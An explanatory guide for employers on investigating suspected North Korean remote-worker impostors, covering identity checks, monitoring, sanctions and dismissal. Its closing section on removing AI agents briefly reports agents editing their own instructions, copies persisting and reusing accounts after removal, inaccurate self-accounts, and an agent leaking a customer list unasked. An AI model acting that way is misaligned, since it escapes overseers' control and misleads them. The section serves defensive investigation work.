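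Face-matching software can add its own bias. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms and found that many wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. A false match is particularly damaging in a search for one person using several names, because it makes two innocent people look like the same fraudster. Software has improved since 2019, so buyers should ask for current error rates by ethnic group.

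In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment decisions based on race or national origin. Welling and colleagues warn that an investigation can lead to a discrimination claim if it disproportionately targets a protected group, even when the concern about fraud is genuine. They recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles and recording the factual reason for each step. A useful test is whether the recorded reason would still justify the check if the worker had a different name and accent.

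Uniform rules can still flag some groups more often than others, so the employer should also compare flag rates between groups. It can do this with the confirmed workers it uses to estimate its false positive rate. If the checks flag 4% of those who speak English as a second language and 1% of the others, the employer should find out which sign causes the difference and whether a more specific one would work as well. A separate team can compare the totals, so investigators do not need to see anyone's ethnicity or first language.

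### Whether employers can demand a US passport

The FBI suggests that requiring a US passport can make fraud harder. This requirement could itself discriminate, because it would exclude permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, who are allowed to work in the United States but generally cannot get a US passport unless they become citizens. It would also exclude the many citizens who have never applied for a passport.

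American law lets new employees choose which documents to show for Form I-9. They can show a US passport or a permanent resident card, or combine documents such as a driving licence and a Social Security card. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers from demanding more or different documents to discriminate by citizenship or national origin. Welling and colleagues advise against "U.S. citizen only" requirements with no legal basis. They also recommend accepting documents that appear valid and referring suspected fraud to trained staff and lawyers.

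The FBI's suggestion would make life harder for impostors, since a passport with a chip is harder to forge than a scan of a driving licence, but the lawyers are concerned with what an employer can safely demand. An employer that follows the suggestion literally for all remote jobs takes a considerable legal risk. Employers can lawfully require citizenship in some cases, such as when a law or government contract requires it for a particular role.

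The requirement would also exclude a lawful permanent resident with years of good work, while allowing a facilitator who has a genuine passport and plans to give the work laptop to someone else.

A safer approach is to keep the identity check separate from Form I-9 and let people choose among equally strong documents. NIST's middle identity assurance level, IAL2, allows such a choice and does not make a passport's strength depend on American citizenship. The employer can make the check after a conditional offer and apply it to everyone in the role. Staff who decide whom to hire do not need to see the documents. These measures reduce the risk of discrimination but do not remove it, so an American employer should still have a lawyer review the procedure.

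The FBI's other suggestions are easier to reconcile with the law. An employer that uses E-Verify has to wait until someone accepts an offer and then check every new hire, not just those who seem foreign. E-Verify compares the details on Form I-9 with government records, so someone using a stolen identity may still pass. Employers in good standing with E-Verify may also inspect I-9 documents over live video, which lets them compare the person's face with the photograph.

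### Comparing hardware checks with keystroke recording

Proportionality is easier to judge by comparing two methods than by looking at one alone. Suppose a company with 10,000 remote workers is deciding whether to check every laptop for remote-control hardware or record every keystroke:

| Question | Checking for remote-control hardware | Recording every keystroke |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Can reveal a device that lets someone abroad operate the laptop | May reveal a change of typist, copied text or software that types |
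| Main weakness | Misses renamed devices and control through a second laptop | Misses an impostor who has typed on the account since the first day |
| What the employer sees | Names and dates of attached devices | Passwords, private messages, searches and deleted drafts |
| Amount of data | A short list for each laptop | About 240 million keystrokes a day, if each worker types for two hours at 40 words a minute |
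| Less intrusive alternatives | Few, because the check already collects little | Hardware checks, login approvals, edit histories and conversations about the work |
| Reasonable retention | Delete clean results, and keep matches until someone has reviewed them | Hard to justify any routine retention |

The hardware check is the better choice on almost every row. Huntress used one to find a suspected impostor whom nobody had reported. The check still needs limits, since a device list can reveal a hearing aid or other medical equipment. The company can avoid most of this exposure by searching only for known remote-control devices instead of copying the whole list into a central database.

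Keystroke recording has a basic flaw as a way to catch impostors. The software has to learn how the right person types before it can detect that someone else is typing. If the impostor has used the laptop since it arrived, the software will learn the impostor's typing as normal. The method might help if an impostor later passes the job to a freelancer, but an unscheduled conversation about the work could expose that too.

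Recording only the timing of keystrokes would capture less than recording the text. But the European Commission's draft treats keystroke analysis as behavioural biometrics, and timing that identifies a particular person can count as specially protected data under the GDPR. Timing can also change with an injury, tiredness or a new keyboard, so a disabled worker may face repeated questions about a condition they had chosen not to disclose.

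On this comparison, a company could justify the hardware check for all 10,000 workers but not the keystroke recorder. It might justify the recorder for one account that already has strong evidence against it, because the recording would affect a single person for a short time.

### Personal data in agents' logs

Monitoring AI agents instead of people does not avoid the privacy problem, because an agent's log contains a lot of information about people. When the expenses agent handles Amina's train fare, it may record her instruction, the receipt and its own notes on the claim. Another receipt might hint at her health or religion, such as one for a hospital car park or a hotel near a religious festival. If the agent searches her mailbox for the receipt, the log may also contain messages from colleagues and friends who have never used the agent.

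The chat history, the agent's tool records and the expenses system may each store a copy of the same receipt. An agent that reads a file of passwords may copy them into its log, where anyone with access to the log can find them. In its written reasoning, an agent might also note that an employee "appears to be ill" when nobody asked it to judge her health. That guess is personal data about her even if it is wrong.

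At first, investigators rarely need more than the basic log of which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. An expense receipt, for example, can stay in the expenses system, with only its reference number in the log. If the company also needs the full conversation, it can remove passwords before saving the text in a separate store, and delete it sooner than the log. Anyone who opens that store should have to give a reason, and the system should record who opened it.

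A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with a person's right to have data deleted. To avoid this, a company can log only the basic record and a digital fingerprint of the conversation, and store the conversation elsewhere in encrypted form. An investigator can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has changed the conversation. When the company no longer needs the conversation, it deletes it or destroys the encryption key. The basic record still identifies Amina, so it needs a deletion date too.

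Agent logs can also be used to monitor the agent's owner covertly. They may show when Amina starts work, how often she asks for help and how many mistakes she corrects. A manager who used them in her annual review would be using security records for a purpose she was never told about. Staff might then switch to an unregistered agent, which the security team cannot see. The company can prevent this by denying managers access to the logs, stating in the register what each log is for, and giving Amina a copy of the entries about her when she asks.

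## Investigating a suspected impostor and responding

Many of the people an employer investigates will be honest, even when two separate checks have flagged them. An investigation therefore has to be able to clear honest workers as well as expose impostors, without giving an impostor time to copy more data.

### The team and the records

A small team can handle most cases, with one person each from security, human resources and the legal department, plus the worker's line manager. The manager knows what the job involves and may be able to explain an unusual tool quickly. But impostors sometimes recommend friends for jobs, or themselves under other names, so a manager who recommended the suspect should answer questions without joining the team. The team should also avoid any mailbox or chat channel that the suspect can read, taking particular care if the suspect administers those systems.

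Welling and colleagues suggest that a lawyer lead or supervise the response, so that the technical work, employment decisions and sanctions analysis stay consistent. CyberScoop's *What to do if your company discovers a North Korean worker* covers a 2025 panel at which the lawyer Evan Wolff said that many cases "seem more HR than cyber at first", and that even companies that rehearse for cyberattacks don't practise for this kind of case.

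Before anyone contacts the worker, the team should copy the existing sign-in logs, device history, payroll changes and hiring file, including interview images and identity documents. It should pause routine deletion of that worker's records and note who made each copy and when. Hardware identifiers are worth keeping even if they look ordinary, because a match could link the case to one at another employer. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that North Korean workers have disguised video capture cards as webcams and used the same disguised device in several jobs.

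The team then tests the innocent explanations. The support desk may have installed the remote desktop program, the worker may have registered a trip abroad, or an outsider may be using an honest worker's account. It helps to write down beforehand which findings would clear the worker and to assign one member to look for them. This stage needs a short deadline because a worker who hasn't been told about the investigation can't correct its mistakes.

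### How much access to remove

The American law firm WSGR advises companies that suspect they have hired a North Korean operative to revoke access immediately. Welling and colleagues advise restricting it proportionately while the investigation continues. Immediate revocation makes sense when the evidence is strong, but an employer that did it after every alert would keep stopping honest people from working. The limits can grow with the evidence:

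| Evidence so far | Example | Access during the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| One weak sign | An impossible-travel alert | No change while the team reviews records |
| One fairly strong sign, or several unrelated ones | An unexplained remote-control device | Email and chat stay open; source code, customer data and payment systems close |
| Strong evidence of a false identity, or an attack in progress | Two workers' documents show the same damaged card; someone tries to install malware | All access ends and the laptop loses its connection to company systems |

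How soon to limit a suspected worker's access also depends on the damage the worker could do. Someone who can delete a customer database warrants an earlier limit than someone who can only edit a test website.

Changing the password may not be enough to lock out a suspected impostor. The FBI warns in *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) that these workers could steal session cookies, small files that keep a browser logged in, and use them on another computer. Administrators therefore need to end every open session and cancel the account's access tokens.

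### Speaking to the worker and deciding

The first conversation can be neutral and specific. For example, the employer can say that it found a remote-control device on the laptop on a certain date and ask what it was for. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the worker should meet a colleague in person, bring original documents and the laptop, and explain some recent work. The employer should pay for the journey, or send someone to a worker who can't travel.

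Some experts recommend a pretext instead. At the 2025 panel, the lawyer Matthew Welling advised telling a suspected North Korean worker that the company was having technical problems, to keep the conversation going. Mike Lombardi of the security company Mandiant said the main aim is usually to get the laptop back, since it may hold evidence that exists nowhere else. A pretext is defensible once the company has established that the worker's identity is false. Before then, it may mean lying to an honest employee who has no chance to answer the real allegation. The company can gain as much time by saying truthfully that it has limited the account while it looks into a security alert.

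A named manager should then decide what to do and record the reasons. The choices include clearing the worker, asking for one more check, treating the matter as an ordinary breach of policy, and dismissing the worker. WSGR advises employers to document the discrepancies they relied on and to enforce the same policies against other staff in similar positions. Dismissing a worker for using unapproved remote desktop software will be hard to justify if the employer ignores it on other staff's laptops.

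### The KnowBe4 case

KnowBe4, a security training company, hired an impostor as a principal software engineer in 2024 and published what happened. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, gave the first account as its chief executive. Grimes, in *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, added more detail. The applicant had passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check, then asked the company to send the laptop to a new address. The response on the evening of 15 July went as follows:

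| US Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:55pm | The worker switched on the laptop and tried to load password-stealing malware, first from a USB device and then from a server on the local network. Security software raised an alert. |
| Within minutes | An analyst offered help over Slack. The worker said they had been fixing a slow router. |
| Soon afterwards | The analyst asked for an audio call. The worker made an excuse and later stopped replying. |
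| About 10:20pm | The security team cut the laptop off from the company's network and went on collecting its logs. |

KnowBe4 shared the data with Mandiant and the FBI, who helped it conclude that the worker was part of the North Korean scheme. It then dismissed the worker for breaking company policy, for example by installing unauthorised software, and asked for the laptop back. The company was surprised when the laptop arrived, and gave it to the FBI.

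The analyst did not suspect an impostor at first and was right to start by offering help, because an honest recruit can also set off a malware alert. But the worker's explanation did not match the alerts, and the worker avoided a call that could have cleared up the discrepancy. The damage was small mainly because new staff could access little beyond email, Slack, Zoom and training. KnowBe4 (2024) reported that the worker had opened only their own inbox.

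Few cases will be this clear. Most impostors do the job they were hired for, so another employer may have only weeks of ambiguous records, without any malware to justify cutting off a worker's access within half an hour.

KnowBe4 afterwards began sending American recruits' laptops to a nearby UPS shop, where the recruits must show photo identification to collect them. This may not have stopped this worker, since The Star's *Firm in US accidentally hires North Korean hacker* (2024) reports that an unknown person collected the laptop from a UPS facility using an identity card with the right name but a different face. The check works only if someone compares the person collecting the laptop with the person interviewed, as Grimes now recommends.

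The accounts also conflict over whether the American whose name the worker used was complicit. Grimes's guide says the worker took the man's identity without permission, but The Star reports, based on an interview with Grimes, that the man took part in the scheme and did the drug test himself. An employer shouldn't treat the owner of an identity as a victim or an accomplice until it has evidence.

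### Dismissal, threats and stolen data

Guidance since 2024 focuses much more on what happens after dismissal. A worker who still hopes for another pay cheque has a reason to cooperate, and Lombardi said most do. Abrupt dismissal removes that reason but leaves the worker with any data they have copied and any access the company has overlooked.

An impostor may have stolen data long before being dismissed. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* describes a contractor who took proprietary data almost immediately after starting work in 2024 and later sent the former employer a ransom demand. Delaying the dismissal would not have protected that data. A short delay helps only if the company uses it to close off access and find out what the worker has taken.

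WSGR says extortion follows in a smaller subset of cases, but no one has published a rate. The FBI warned in 2025 that some workers had published companies' code. Greig quotes a later FBI finding that North Korean workers have hired Americans to turn up at victim companies to intimidate them. Otto adds that workers' former managers have received threats after firings.

Before dismissing a suspected impostor, the company should be ready to end all the worker's sessions at once, replace any shared passwords and keys the worker knew, and tell the manager and reception staff whom to call about a threat. The dismissal message can be short and name the policy breach without speculating about nationality. The FBI advises victims to report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center as quickly as possible, examine the worker's network activity, and use intrusion-detection software to capture what happens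 on the suspect device. The company should report threats of violence to the police immediately. Paying a ransom to a North Korean worker would breach US sanctions, and the worker could keep a copy of the data anyway.

A prepaid courier is the simplest way to recover the laptop. Welling said some workers arrange for someone to return it for money, but paying could breach sanctions. Staff should photograph the laptop before cleaning it and copy its drive before anyone uses it again. Grimes reports that several employers got laptops back with a yellow note on the lid naming the company, apparently so the laptop farm could tell the laptops apart.

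The search for copied data should cover personal cloud storage and code repositories, where the FBI says workers have copied company code. Reviewers should also check any code the worker changed. The logs won't show the worker's own screen recordings, so the company should assume the worker may have copied everything they opened. It should list that material and use the list to work out which customers, regulators and insurers it has to notify. Auditing and securing systems afterward can be expensive. SHRM cites a scheme in which this work cost victim companies more than $500,000.

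### Wages, sanctions and reporting

US sanctions generally prohibit payments to North Korean workers. Liability is strict, so the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can penalise a company even if it did not know whom it was paying. Fisch and colleagues report that OFAC had taken no action against a deceived employer by June 2026. But an employer that keeps paying after it discovers the truth could not expect the same leniency.

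Companies outside the United States can be liable too. McGuireWoods' *OFAC Enforcement Action Targets Non-U.S. Business Purchasing Services from North Korean Firm* (2024) describes how Mondo, a foreign company, caused American banks to violate US sanctions by paying a North Korean business through them. Mondo knew it was dealing with North Koreans, so the case offers little guidance on how OFAC would treat a deceived employer. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that employing North Korean workers may also breach export controls.

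The hardest decision is often whether to keep paying a suspect. The company may breach sanctions if it pays someone who proves to be North Korean, but withholding an honest worker's salary may break wage law and leave them unable to pay the rent. The sanctions lawyer Caroline Brown told the 2025 panel that the answer depends on the facts and the company's tolerance for risk. In WSGR's view, wage laws don't override sanctions. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice and considering a blocked or escrow account for money that may belong to a sanctioned person.

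A VPN alert is not enough reason to stop someone's pay. The team should try to establish the worker's identity before the next payday. Before withholding pay, it also needs evidence of a link to North Korea, because an impostor without one may still have a claim to wages for work done.

American companies have several separate reporting decisions to make:

| Report | When it applies | Required? |
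|---|---|---|
| FBI field office, online complaint centre or tip line | A suspected North Korean worker, stolen data or extortion | No general duty |
| OFAC report of blocked property | The company holds wages or other property that sanctions require it to freeze | Yes |
| Voluntary self-disclosure to OFAC | The company may already have made prohibited payments | No |
| Notice to regulators, customers or insurers | The worker had access to personal or contractually protected data | Depends on the law and the contract |

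Self-disclosure can halve the starting point for a penalty. Mondaq reports that Unicat, which had wilfully broken sanctions, faced a maximum penalty of $8,035,626, and that OFAC cut the base amount to $4,017,813 because the company had come forward. Other factors reduced the final penalty only slightly, to $3,882,797. An employer deceived by an impostor should have a stronger case for leniency, but disclosure also gives the government a record of every payment. If the FBI contacted the employer first, Brown said, the decision whether to disclose depends partly on whether the FBI has already told OFAC.

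The person whose identity the impostor used may also need help. Otto reports that prosecutors in one case alleged that there were false employment records in the names of more than 25 victims. The FBI tells people who receive a tax form for a job they never held to contact the business that issued it, so the employer should have someone ready to answer them. It should also correct the tax and wage records it filed.

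### Fair treatment of a worker who may be innocent

American law often requires little of an employer here, since most staff work at will and can lose their jobs for any lawful reason. Other countries require more. In Britain, for example, the Acas code of practice, which employment tribunals take into account, calls for a meeting, a right of appeal, and any suspension to be brief. A fair process also helps the employer, because it is the best chance to find out if the alert was wrong.

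Once the team has secured the records, it should tell the worker in writing which facts need explaining, what access it has limited and when it will review those limits. The letter should make clear that a suspension is not a finding of guilt. It doesn't have to reveal every detection method, but "security concerns" alone is too vague for the worker to answer.

The worker then needs time and the means to reply. Someone locked out of their calendar and email may not be able to prove they were visiting family on the day of a foreign login, so the employer should retrieve those records on request. It should also allow an interpreter or a companion at the meeting. The person who decides must be free to reject the software's score and should not be the analyst who raised the alert. A different manager should hear any appeal.

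If the worker is genuine, the employer should immediately restore their access and any lost pay. It should also tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that it was wrong, including any staffing agency, client or police force it contacted. The risk score and personnel file should be corrected too. In the European Union, people have a legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. It is worth keeping a short, restricted note of the innocent explanation, such as the use of a VPN, because the same activity could otherwise trigger another investigation.

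### Removing an agent

If an agent is causing harm, the company should revoke its credentials before investigating, because it can do a lot of damage before staff can meet to discuss it. If the agent isn't causing harm, engineers should save its working memory before stopping it, because shutting it down may erase that memory.

An administrator can disable a registered agent's identity. If an agent is using an employee's account, the administrator has to withdraw the agent application's permission to access the account, end all sessions and change the password. Changing only the password may leave the permission in place. The employee should get new credentials quickly unless there is a reason to restrict the employee's access too.

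Investigators need the agent's instructions, conversation history, tool logs and permissions, along with the name and version of the model. They should look for earlier versions of the instructions, because some agents can edit their own, as MJ Rathbun could. They can also question a copy of the agent that has no live access, since a direct question can bring an admission, as it did from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They should check its answers against the logs, because the agent may be wrong about what it did. Rerunning the task with invented data can show whether the instructions produce the same behaviour.

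The register should list the owner of each approved agent. For an unapproved agent, the team can trace who granted its permissions, whose computer it ran on and who paid for the model. If this points to a contractor, the staffing agency may know who was actually doing the work. An agent behind an invented persona is harder to trace. The company can ask the platforms and AI providers involved to preserve their records, though each may hold only part of the history.

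Finally, the team has to look for other copies of the agent. One may be running on a schedule, on a second computer or in a colleague's account. The search should include any accounts, files and public messages the agent created, because another copy could use them, as happened at the AI Security Institute. The company should also keep watching for attempts to use the revoked credentials, which could mean a copy is still running.

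### Who answers for an employee's agent

Nobody can discipline or sue an agent, so responsibility rests with the people and organisations behind it. The employer will usually have to answer to customers and regulators. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for what it said, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. That was a small claim about a company's own tool, but an employer would probably have little more success blaming software that an employee had connected.

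Inside the organisation, an employee who hands an account to an agent is responsible for giving it access and for failing to supervise it, but not for choosing everything it did. If an employee lets an agent sort their mailbox and it sends a customer list to an outsider without being told to, the employee has been negligent, perhaps seriously, but has not stolen the list. If they told the agent to send it, they are as responsible as if they had sent it themselves.

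The employee is more to blame if they ignored a clear ban, gave the agent far more access than the task needed, or hid the damage. The employer is more to blame if it had no rule or left a request to register the agent unanswered for months. A manager who knew about the agent and welcomed the faster work shares the responsibility. The agent's supplier may owe compensation if its product was faulty, depending on the contract and the law.

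If an employee blames an AI agent for an action and the logs contain only the employee's name, the agent's own history and the speed of the activity may help show which of them did it. If that evidence doesn't settle the question, the employer can still discipline the employee for sharing the account, but it should not treat the disputed act as deliberate.
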